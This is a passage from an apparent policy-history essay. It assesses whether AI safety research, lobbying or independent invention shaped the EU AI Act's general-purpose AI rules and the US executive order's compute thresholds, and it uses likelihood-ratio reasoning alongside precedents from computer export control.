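A wrong date can easily spoil this kind of test. Wang's thesis, for example, wrongly puts ChatGPT's release in early 2022, which would make the French draft look like a response to it.

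There is much stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that ChatGPT led Parliament to write tougher rules. In February 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems that generate text without human oversight as high-risk, a category that would have included ChatGPT. By April they had moved to separate rules for foundation models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes Parliament's position as the first draft to take full account of these developments.

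Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Commission's original proposal, also blames ChatGPT. According to Silicon Continent, he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ in 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". Mazzini knew the negotiations well, but he now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all. He also has an obvious reason to blame panic for what others added to his draft.

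His account doesn't rule out the safety advocates' influence either. One of the best-known warnings was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. ChatGPT may have drawn attention to the letter, which may in turn have made ChatGPT seem more alarming.

### What the safety advocates can claim

Uuk (2026) gives the advocates' side in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, citing the institute's submission to the August 2021 public consultation as evidence that people had noticed the problem long before ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore".

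Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and research. According to the note about him under the article, he contributed to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, so he has the usual interest in claiming influence. But anyone can check the date of a submission to a public consultation, and he writes that "other stakeholders" gave the same warning. That acknowledgement makes his account more believable, but it also weakens the case for the institute's influence, because the presidency might have acted on someone else's submission.

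The content of the November 2021 draft also fits poorly with the claim that the warning caused it. Uuk rightly describes the draft as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but the draft left most general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone used it for a purpose that the Act covered. AI developers could have been quite happy with that. The warning may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the draft is hardly evidence that officials had accepted the case for regulating developers. The French draft fits the claim much better, though it came ten months after the warning, which left plenty of time for other influences.

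Gstrein and colleagues report that the institute later published a position paper for the final negotiations, which Uuk co-wrote. It recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, and the final Act has a single general-purpose AI category. This looks like a clearer success for the institute, but Wang interprets the same change of terminology as a defeat for Parliament, which had wanted heavier duties for foundation models. If the change is about equally likely whether the advocates were winning or losing, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides almost no evidence about their influence.

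The word "corrigibility" in Parliament's position is a more promising lead. It appears in a list of qualities that foundation models should have, alongside more familiar ones such as predictability and cybersecurity. AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. But in ordinary English the word just means that something can be corrected, so a drafter could have chosen it without knowing the research. Members of Parliament propose amendments in writing, so a researcher could look for the first amendment that contains the word and ask whoever proposed it where the word came from.

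### What the Act's own logic explains

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It would have imposed strict duties on software that screens job applicants but not on spam filters. A model that can do both tasks has no obvious place in such a law, and a careful lawyer could notice this without having read about AI safety.

If this explanation is right, much of the early debate should be about which company is responsible for what, and it was. The Commission had already acknowledged in its proposal that several companies may contribute to one AI system, but left them to arrange their cooperation by contract. General-purpose AI came up when the Council discussed how to divide the legal duties between those companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, similarly described Parliament's aim in 2023 as a "holistic value chain" approach, according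 to Gstrein and colleagues. This meant dealing with problems such as language biases early in a model's development, whatever people later used it for.

The Act's logic explains some of the final rules better than others:

- **Information for other companies.** Every provider of a GPAI model must give the companies that build on it the information they need. This follows directly from the problem of dividing responsibility, so safety research isn't needed to explain it.
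- **Copyright.** Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Neither AI safety research nor the Act's original structure is a good explanation for this. Authors and publishers are more obvious candidates.
- **Systemic risk.** Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Uuk gives large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples of the risks that EU officials now look for in such models.

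The systemic-risk duties are the best place to look for the influence of AI safety research, because a gap in the law's categories would not by itself lead drafters to require adversarial testing. However, the Digital Services Act of 2022 already required very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks", so the drafters could have taken the term from that law and the list of dangers from somewhere else.

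The duties therefore probably have different origins, and a researcher should trace each one from the draft in which it first appeared.

### Lobbying and the late weakening of the rules

Wang's thesis is about why lawmakers resisted heavy lobbying until June 2023 and then gave way by December. It covers how the rules changed between June 2022 and December 2023, so it can't show where the rules came from.

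Lobbying was intense. Members of Parliament registered 287 meetings about the AI Act in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Meetings peaked in March, at 67, but Parliament's position in June was stricter than the Council's. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He took this back two days later, after European politicians reacted angrily.

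On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy told the other member states that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models and preferred voluntary codes of conduct. They repeated this in a joint paper ten days later. The final deal included binding rules, but Wang calculates that the threshold for the stricter tier (10^25 operations) excluded almost every model then available except GPT-4. The negotiators also weakened or dropped several of Parliament's requirements, including outside audits.

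Wang credits two European start-ups, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. Mistral registered only three meetings with members of Parliament, far fewer than Google or Microsoft. But its lobbyist and shareholder Cédric O was a former French minister for digital affairs, and Aleph Alpha met members of the German government at least 12 times between June and November. The thesis tests three reasons why the start-ups might have succeeded where the American companies had failed:

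| Hypothesis | Wang's finding |
|---|---|
| They had privileged access to their own governments | Supported |
| They used different arguments or tactics | Rejected, because both groups warned about Europe's competitiveness and combined private meetings with public statements |
| Governments trusted their information more | Plausible, but the evidence is indirect |

The rejection of the second hypothesis is the most convincing part. If both groups did the same thing, that can't explain why one did better.

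The evidence for privileged access is weaker than it looks. It relies on there being few records of American companies lobbying national governments over the AI Act, but meetings can easily go unrecorded. Wang also cites research which found that large technology companies had lobbied national governments directly over the Digital Services Act.

It isn't clear that the American companies failed, either. In October 2023 Microsoft recommended a compute threshold to separate the most advanced foundation models from the rest, and the final deal contains one. Google had argued in September for focusing on the most capable models in high-risk settings, although it later objected to the proposed tiers. The start-ups and the American companies both wanted lighter rules, so a lighter final text doesn't show which of them was responsible.

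The three governments might also have protected their own AI companies without being asked. The best evidence against this comes from LobbyControl, a German campaign group, which found that ministers had discussed Aleph Alpha's objections one by one. This is strong evidence that the arguments reached the government, but it doesn't show that they changed its position. A memo recommending a new position because of those arguments would be a smoking gun.

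Time pressure could also explain part of the compromise. Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December, and the European elections were due the following June. The last round of talks took about 36 hours, and negotiators who badly wanted a deal may have given up requirements they would otherwise have kept.

Dates also help to check whether the earlier lobbying had an effect. In late September 2022 the Czech presidency postponed the detailed requirements for general-purpose AI. Wang treats this as a response to pressure from companies, while the Council's stated reason was to give member states the final decision on how the requirements would apply. Google had sent the Commission its objections in July, early enough that they could have had an effect. An industry letter that Wang also mentions is dated 27 September, which was probably too late. In November, 23 companies and research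 organisations asked the presidency to delete the section on general-purpose AI, but it stayed in.

Wang acknowledges that missing documents leave gaps in the causal chain. Even so, lobbying through national governments is a plausible explanation for how far the rules weakened. It doesn't explain why a binding tier for the most powerful models survived the opposition of the EU's three largest economies. Parliament and the Commission both defended it, so their files are the first place to look for the influence of safety advocates in the final negotiations.

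### Von der Leyen and the extinction statement

The Commission proposed the Act, and a speech by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, seems to provide a smoking gun. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, three months before the final deal, she echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement from that May on the risk of extinction from AI. Silicon Continent mentions the speech as part of the alarm that led to the rules on general-purpose AI.

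The speech is very good evidence that the statement had reached her or her speechwriters, because they are unlikely to have come up with such similar language on their own. It is weak evidence that the statement shaped the Act.

By the time she spoke, the Commission, the Council and Parliament had all adopted their opening positions. Parliament's negotiators had decided on separate rules for foundation models in April, a month before the statement existed, so neither the statement nor the speech can have prompted those rules. They could only have affected the last stage of the negotiations, when the rules were getting weaker.

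Von der Leyen could plausibly have given the same speech even if the statement had no effect on the Act. Politicians often mention a prominent warning to show that they take a subject seriously, or to promote a law already on its way. Suppose the chance of her giving the speech was 60% if the statement had influenced the Commission's negotiators and 50% if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 25% probability of influence to only 29%.

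An effect is most plausible in the Commission's 20 November compromise, which kept stricter duties for the most powerful models despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy. But the Spanish presidency had proposed a similar tier in October, and the Commission needed something that Parliament would accept. A note from before 20 November in which von der Leyen's office told the negotiators to keep the tier because of the risk of extinction would be much stronger evidence than the speech.

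## Independent invention of the same idea

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence depends on how probable that evidence would be if the research had played no part. When the evidence is a shared idea, we need to know how often people with no contact come up with the same idea.

Independent invention is most likely when people face the same problem, have the same tools and follow the same news. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations a few months before Executive Order 14110 adopted the same one. Bommasani (2023), in *Drawing Lines*, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, the largest publicly disclosed model at the time. The next power of ten is 10^26, so anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing model would have chosen it, whether or not they had read *Frontier AI Regulation*. Computing power was also an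 obvious thing to measure, because developers can estimate it before they start training. The match is still evidence of a connection, but a match on an unusual number like 3.7 × 10^26 would be much stronger evidence.

### How often discoveries coincide

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases, 148 according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*.

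Robert Merton, another sociologist, took up the subject in 1961. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people turn to the problem. He pointed out that others had been independently rediscovering this explanation for well over a century.

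Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of independent discovery. Of those from before 1700, 92% led to serious disputes over who was first, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) suggested that scientists had become less inclined to assume that a matching discovery was borrowed, because they knew how many others were working in their field. AI policy was a crowded field by 2023, so similar caution about assuming that an idea was borrowed seems reasonable there.

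Lists like these show that independent discovery happens but not how often, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together studies that allow a rate to be estimated:

| Data | What counts as a coincidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else publishes the result first | About 2.5% of projects |
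| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work out the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–11 | Several papers introduce the same technical term in one year | 5.6% of new terms |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Two applicants dispute who invented something first | 0.02% of applications |

Clancy thinks the 5.6% is too high, partly because one author may have written several of the papers. He concludes that independent discovery is rare for most ideas but relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. This fits Lemley's report in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

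These rates don't apply directly to law. Legislators choose from a fairly short list of familiar devices, such as licences, reporting duties and tiers, so they will probably choose the same one much more than 3% of the time. Coincidences in the details of a law should be rarer than coincidences in its general approach. Two teams can find the same protein structure because it exists in nature, but nothing in nature determines whether companies should report an incident within 15 days or 20.

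### Similar people, similar ideas

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from a common ancestor. This is now known as Galton's problem. If ten US states pass the same rule on AI, nine of them may have copied the first, so the number of states doesn't show that ten legislatures separately found the rule sensible.

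The opposite mistake is to see influence between people who would have agreed anyway. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. But they may also have become friends because they both like thrills, which would be a case of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term "environmental confounding" for cases like the collapsing bridge, in which connected people are exposed to the same events. For example, researchers and officials who knew each other could have reached the same idea separately in response to the release of ChatGPT.

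Suppose that half of 100 officials already worry about advanced AI. Worried officials are more likely to meet safety researchers and more likely to propose strict rules, but the meetings themselves change nobody's mind. The table shows how many officials in each group propose strict rules:

| | Met researchers | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Already worried | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
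| Not worried | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All officials | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Meeting researchers had no effect on whether officials proposed strict rules, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it made them two and a half times as likely to do so.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that data on ties and behaviour generally cannot separate influence from prior similarity under three conditions:

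- a trait that nobody has measured affects who forms ties with whom;
- the same trait affects what those people do;
- the investigator can only observe, and can't run an experiment.

To solve the problem, the investigator needs either stronger assumptions or better data on the hidden trait, because neither knowing who acted first nor assuming that all the relationships are linear is enough. The data must cover either everything in the trait that affects people's behaviour or everything in it that affects their ties. In the example, surveying the officials before they met any researchers would be enough, because it would reveal the first two rows of the table.

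This is a serious problem for arguments based on guest lists, career histories or the choice of advisers, such as Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead Britain's AI taskforce. But the result is about patterns of ties and behaviour, so a historian can still learn something from an email in which an official says where a clause came from.

### Telling copying from coincidence

Dates can rule out a paper as the source of an idea, but not coincidence. Evidence that the drafters had access to the paper makes coincidence less likely, though access is hard to judge. Merton tells of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, whose 1956 textbook numbered its tables by the page they appeared on. A reader wrote to say that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that a predecessor had left him a copy of the handbook, and that he might have looked inside and forgotten. Psychologists call mistaking a forgotten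 memory for a new idea cryptomnesia. A drafter who sincerely denies having borrowed an idea may therefore be wrong, especially if there was a copy of the paper in the office.

Shared details that the problem doesn't require are better evidence of borrowing. For example, California's SB 53 lists the same three criteria in the same order as the working group's report.

Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. California's staff analysis of SB 53 cites pages 123–126 of a statement that is one sentence long. If another state's analysis cited the same pages, its staff would almost certainly have copied the citation from California's analysis or from a document that both had used.

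### Working out a comparison group

Shalizi and Thomas describe another way to deal with prior similarity, which Elwert and Christakis used in 2008. The method adds a third person who resembles the first as closely as the second does but can't have influenced the first. Any apparent influence from the third person must come from similarity, so the second person's apparent influence is evidence of real influence only to the extent that it exceeds the third's.

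A claim that a law took an idea from a paper can be tested by checking how often the idea appears in proposals on the same problem, from the same period, by people with no link to the drafters. Suppose a law has two tiers of duties, as an earlier research paper proposed, and 20 of 100 unconnected proposals have them too. The probability of a match is at most 1 if the drafters took their scheme from the paper, and about 0.20 if there was no connection. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.20 = 5.

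That would raise the probability that the paper was the source from 25% to at most about 63%. If 60 of the 100 proposals had two tiers, the ratio would be at most 1.7, and the probability would rise to at most about 36%.

Several things can make the ratio misleading:

- **Searching for the match.** Someone who reads ten unconnected papers has an 89% chance of finding at least one with two tiers (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Finding one is then almost no evidence of influence.
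- **Copying within the group.** With 100 independent proposals, the 95% interval for the share with two tiers is about 13–29%, so the maximum ratio could be anywhere from 3.5 to 7.5. If the 100 were really ten originals with nine copies each, the interval would be about 6–51%, and the maximum ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 18. This is Galton's problem again.
- **Counting related features separately.** Suppose that 20 proposals have two tiers and 10 sort models by their number of users. Multiplying 5 by 10 gives a ratio of 50. But if 8 proposals have both features, the correct maximum is 100/8 = 12.5.

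If a feature appears in none of the 100 proposals, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3%, so the data would support a ratio of only about 33, not an infinite one.

### Stanford's two tiers and the AI Act's

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a two-tier proposal for the EU AI Act on 1 December 2023, eight days before the final deal (Stanford CRFM, 2023). All foundation models would face disclosure rules, and "high-impact" models would face stricter duties. The final Act also has two tiers. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, August 2024) compared the proposal with the final Act. Bommasani and Percy Liang helped to write both the comparison and the proposal.

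| Feature | Stanford proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two tiers, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and similar groups | Two tiers, with a partial exemption for open-source models |
| Default test for the upper tier | Demonstrated impact on the market or society | 10^25 operations in training |
| Other possible tests | Non-impact measures, if impact can't be measured | Business users, registered users, evaluation results and others |
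| Summary of training data | No specific mention of copyright | No specific mention of copyright |
| Adversarial testing in the upper tier | Yes | Yes |
| Access for independent auditors | Yes, in the upper tier | No |
| Incident reports from users and other outsiders | Yes, in the upper tier | No |

The shared structure is weak evidence that the Act drew on the proposal, because tiers are a standard way to avoid burdening everyone equally. Bommasani compared them to tax brackets. He also listed others who were already using or considering tiers for AI models, including the White House and the non-profit Partnership on AI. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, suggested separating "systemically important" models from the rest. Bruegel and Bommasani both cited the EU's Digital Services Act as a model, so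 their proposals are not fully independent.

The dates count more strongly against the claim. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a report that the Commission had suggested two tiers during talks on 2 and 3 October. By 24 October, Spain's presidency of the Council had circulated a three-tier plan, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued against multiple tiers that month.

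Stanford CRFM wrote that it was adopting two tiers "in line with Spain" and that it meant its proposal as a compromise between the negotiators' positions. The proposal therefore resembles the Act partly because CRFM took ideas from the people negotiating the Act. Open Future, a European campaign group for open access to knowledge, has a better claim to the idea on dates alone. It noted that the Commission's suggestion resembled a policy paper it had published in July, but that resemblance doesn't by itself show that the Commission took the idea from the paper.

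Most of the other matches also have simpler explanations. The Digital Services Act already sorts online platforms by their number of users, so a European drafter could easily have thought of counting a model's users. Stanford CRFM itself traced its requirement for adversarial testing to Biden's executive order.

The summary of training data is the most promising match. Parliament's version mentioned copyright, and both the Stanford proposal and the final Act dropped the mention. A drafter could have skipped this small change, but many people might have made it independently to simplify the rule. To test whether the Act took the change from the proposal, a researcher could look for the first negotiating draft that contains it and count how many other proposals had made the same change. If the draft predates 1 December, the published proposal can't be its source.

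The differences count somewhat against the claim. Bommasani had warned against relying on computing power alone, yet the Act uses it as the default test. The negotiators also omitted external auditing and incident reports from outsiders, both of which Stanford CRFM had linked to a paper by Guha and colleagues. The parts with the clearest research origin are therefore missing, though drafters can borrow from a proposal without accepting all of it.

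None of this rules out earlier private influence. Bommasani and colleagues report that they "extensively engaged" with EU legislators in the months after June 2023. A dated note from that summer recommending two tiers would make the claim of influence much stronger, because it would predate the Commission's October suggestion.

### Ideas that look obvious afterwards

A researcher can also dismiss real influence because an idea now seems obvious. Parliament's position of June 2023 treated all providers of foundation models equally, even though its negotiators had spent months on the subject. They may have considered tiers and rejected them, but tiers can't have been so obvious that every careful drafter would have adopted them.

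Evidence on scientific discovery also suggests that an idea may go unpublished for decades if one researcher doesn't publish it. Clancy estimates that the chance of someone else publishing a given idea is 2–3% a year, which implies a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. He cautions that the rate may change over time and is probably higher for important ideas. He also describes how the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations to enemy research fell by 85%, and the two groups' research subjects drifted apart.

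People also tend to stop citing the source of a successful idea once it becomes familiar enough, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." An official in 2026 might describe testing a model for dangerous abilities as common sense without knowing that someone first had to propose it.

The best protection against this error is to judge how obvious an idea was from documents written before it spread. Suppose that 2 of 100 proposals from before July 2023 had two tiers, and 20 of 100 from November 2023 did. The likelihood ratio for a match could then be as high as 50 for a draft from early July, but no higher than 5 for one from November.

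## Shared sources in export control and biosecurity

If a research paper and an AI law share a feature that is rare among unconnected proposals, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the law's drafters may not have taken the feature from research. Researchers and drafters may both have taken it from an older law or practice without reading each other's work. This common-cause problem is serious for AI law because, in the 1990s, US officials were already setting numerical limits on powerful computers and making companies keep records about them.

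A comparison group solves the problem only if its members knew the older practice as well as the drafters did. Officials at the Commerce Department, which runs most US export controls, would think of a numerical limit on computing much sooner than most people who write about AI. Comparing their rule with the average proposal would make its match with a research paper look more surprising than it was.

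### What two copies share with their ancestor

Editors of ancient and medieval texts have faced the same problem for centuries. The original is usually lost, and they have to work out which surviving copies were made from which others. If two copies contain the same odd mistake and no other copy does, one scribe probably copied the other, or both used a lost copy that already had it. A shared correct sentence does not show that two copies are linked, because each scribe could have taken it from the original.

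The same reasoning works for laws:

1. Find the older text or practice.
2. Set aside everything that the research and the law both share with it.
3. See whether they share anything new.
4. Discount anything new that two people could easily have added separately.

Suppose a research paper keeps a feature of an old rule, and anyone who draws on either source keeps that feature 90% of the time. A law's drafters will then include it with a probability of 0.9 whether they worked from the paper or from the old rule, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. Now suppose the paper adds a new feature. Drafters who used the paper would keep it 90% of the time, but drafters who used only the old rule might think of it 5% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. These figures are invented, but they show why new features are much stronger evidence than old ones that the drafters used the paper.

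Two news articles about the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 share a mistake. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the order counts the total operations in a training run, however long the run takes. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* has the same mistake because KSL reprinted the story. The identical sentences around the mistake make the copying certain. The mistake alone would not, because writers often confuse the two units independently.

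Laws are harder to trace than manuscripts for two reasons. Drafters change their sources on purpose, so a feature missing from a law is only weak evidence that they didn't use a paper that has it. They also combine several sources. Editors of manuscripts call this contamination, and it can place one copy on two branches of the family tree.

### Limits on fast computers

The United States has long restricted exports of high-performance computers. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes these computers as "dual-use items". For more than a decade, officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical maximum speed, and GAO warned that it didn't measure actual performance on any particular task.

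| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Officials raised the limits, sorted countries into four tiers and made manufacturers keep records of who used any exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | The limit for tier 2 countries rose from 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS, and the limit for tier 3 rose from 7,000 |
| January 2002 | The president announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia |
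| April 2006 | Officials replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops |

The 1996 changes moved much of the work from government to companies. According to GAO's 1998 review *Export Controls*, the number of export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exporters became responsible for screening and reporting on their customers. The reports the government received were incomplete.

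Officials kept raising the limits because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) records the changes made that August. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the January 2002 increase focused on how widely such computers were available, and called for more thorough analysis. GAO's earlier *Computer Export Controls* had asked for clearer criteria.

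The unit also became outdated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the computer industry complained that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology. Officials eventually agreed, and in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), they described the old measure as difficult to calculate and poor at ranking computers.

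People who later objected that AI compute thresholds were arbitrary, or would soon be obsolete, were therefore repeating an old argument. The order's drafters told the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. They may have learned to do this from that history, but they could also have thought of it from watching computers improve.

### AI research had already changed export control

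In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation, and also considered how quickly the chip could exchange data with others. The revision of 17 October 2023 replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, which is processing power relative to a chip's area. CSET (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) commented on the revision.

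Ben Buchanan, who worked on these rules in the White House, traced them partly to AI research. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how an AI model's performance improves as developers use more data and computing power. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power.

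Buchanan has an interest in presenting the policy as far-sighted, but his article was written before he joined the government and records what he thought then. He also said that officials justified the controls by citing uses of the chips such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Someone who read only the official reasons could easily miss the influence of AI research.

By 2023, export control was therefore no longer a source independent of AI research. If the executive order's drafters borrowed from the chip rules, some of what they borrowed may have come indirectly from that research. It wasn't necessarily safety research, though, since the scaling-laws paper was about predicting performance.

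### Proposals to regulate training runs

Several people suggested rules for large training runs in the months before the order. The earliest dated proposal covered here came from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. On 19 April 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The same recommendation included export controls on chips.

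Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to a House committee on 22 June, this time with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Regulation* used the same number in July, so that paper can't be the number's first source. In September, Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, suggested the same threshold for requiring developers to protect their models from theft and submit to an independent assessment, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

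*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned, undated memo, proposes licences for large clusters, for training runs and for releasing powerful models. It links to a paper from April 2023, so the surviving version is no older than that.

| Text | Training runs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips |
| Unsigned memo | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 chips |
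| Matheny, June | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips |
| Alstott, September | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips |
| Executive order, October | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^20 operations per second |

"Bit operations" is an unusual unit for AI training, so it is a useful clue to the number's source. It would make sense as a borrowing from the 2022 chip rule, which also multiplied operations by bits. If Matheny meant the unit that way, his first number showed an influence from export control that was no longer visible by June.

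The change of unit also makes the two numbers look further apart than they were. AI developers commonly used 16 bits per operation, so 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations (10^27/16). Matheny therefore probably raised the threshold by about 60% between April and June, although comparing only the exponents would suggest that he lowered it tenfold.

The memo almost certainly has a connection to RAND. Its unusual unit and three example numbers, including a threshold of 100 billion parameters for finished models, also appear in Matheny's April testimony. The memo and Alstott's testimony also share a 20-word passage that ends "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". These overlaps don't show who wrote the memo, which text came first, or whether anyone in the White House saw the memo.

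### The executive order's rule, part by part

The order's rule has at least five parts, and they don't all have the same explanation.

| Part | Export control | Biosecurity | Safety research and advice | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical line | Yes, in the 1990s | Possible, but not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Total operations in training | No, it measured speed | No | Yes, from April 2023 | Yes, for planning |
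| The value 10^26 | No | No | Yes, from June 2023 | Only as the size to exceed |
| 10^23 for biological models | No | Explains the worry, not the number | Not in the RAND texts | No |
| A duty to report | Yes, for exports | Partly | Yes, from April 2023 | No |

**The numerical line** is no evidence that the drafters used AI safety research. Export-control officials had drawn lines like this for years.

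The unit is more informative. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares total computation to the distance a car has travelled and contrasts it with a chip's performance, which is a rate. MTOPS was also a rate. A computer at the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS would need about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody could have reached the order's threshold by adjusting the old one for faster machines.

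AI developers already used total operations to plan training runs and predict the results, and people who wanted to regulate AI could adopt the same unit as a legal test. It suits regulation because a slow cluster that runs for a long time can produce the same model as a fast one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal published in the same month as the order, made a similar case for rules on cloud computing. Controlling remote access would let a government regulate how much computing a customer used, which limits on chip purchases can't do as precisely.

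The order also sets a speed threshold for clusters, a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second, which resembles the old export measure much more closely than the threshold of 10^26 total operations does. A cluster at the speed limit could reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The cluster threshold is much higher than RAND had suggested in public. At the speed Jack Clark of Anthropic assumed for Nvidia's H100 chip, it corresponds to about 50,000 chips, compared with Alstott's 10,000. Either RAND gave the White House different advice in private or someone else chose the figure.

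The 10^26 figure appears in the RAND testimony but not in export control, so it passes the test for a new shared feature. But it was a round number just above the training compute of the largest known model, so two people could more easily have chosen it independently.

The lower threshold of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, is the best clue to an unknown contributor. Biosecurity explains why someone would worry about these models, but the field has no tradition of counting training operations. The number does not appear in either of Matheny's 2023 statements or in Alstott's. The memo states that data useful for designing bioweapons needed "a separate effort", but it proposes no threshold for that data. A document from before October 2023 containing 10^23 would therefore be much more revealing than another containing 10^26.

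**The duty to report** has an old precedent in the records that exporters had to keep. What is new is that the order uses the Defense Production Act to get reports on AI training inside the United States. Matheny recommended this in April, and the memo called the same power a "novel, though credible" way to track AI. This is good evidence of a link between RAND and the order, but Matheny had worked in the White House until June 2022 and may have discussed the idea with colleagues there, in which case RAND and the drafters could both have taken it from those conversations.

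The order's rules on cloud customers, by contrast, are weak evidence of RAND's influence. Matheny and Alstott both recommended "know your customer" checks, which banks have long used against money laundering, and the order requires officials to propose a version of them for foreign customers. But the drafters explicitly built on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which already dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

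### Why 10^26?

People who proposed or defended the number mostly explained it as a way to separate existing models from future ones. Alstott described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The memo similarly placed the line of 10^27 bit operations "just beyond the current frontier".

State Senator Scott Wiener gave a slightly different reason for the threshold when he defended California's SB 1047. According to ABC News, he told the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that it was a clear way to exclude models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. The people who wrote such rules acknowledged that the threshold was an imperfect starting point, and both Wiener and the White House treated it as temporary.

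None of these explanations identifies a danger that begins at 10^26. Sara Hooker, who led research at the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a measure of risk. Safety research could therefore explain why officials wanted a threshold above existing models without explaining why they chose 10^26.

### The threshold in California and Europe

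SB 53 follows the federal order's wording closely, keeping the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. California's legislators left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, so a researcher who started with SB 53 would find no sign that the order drew on biosecurity.

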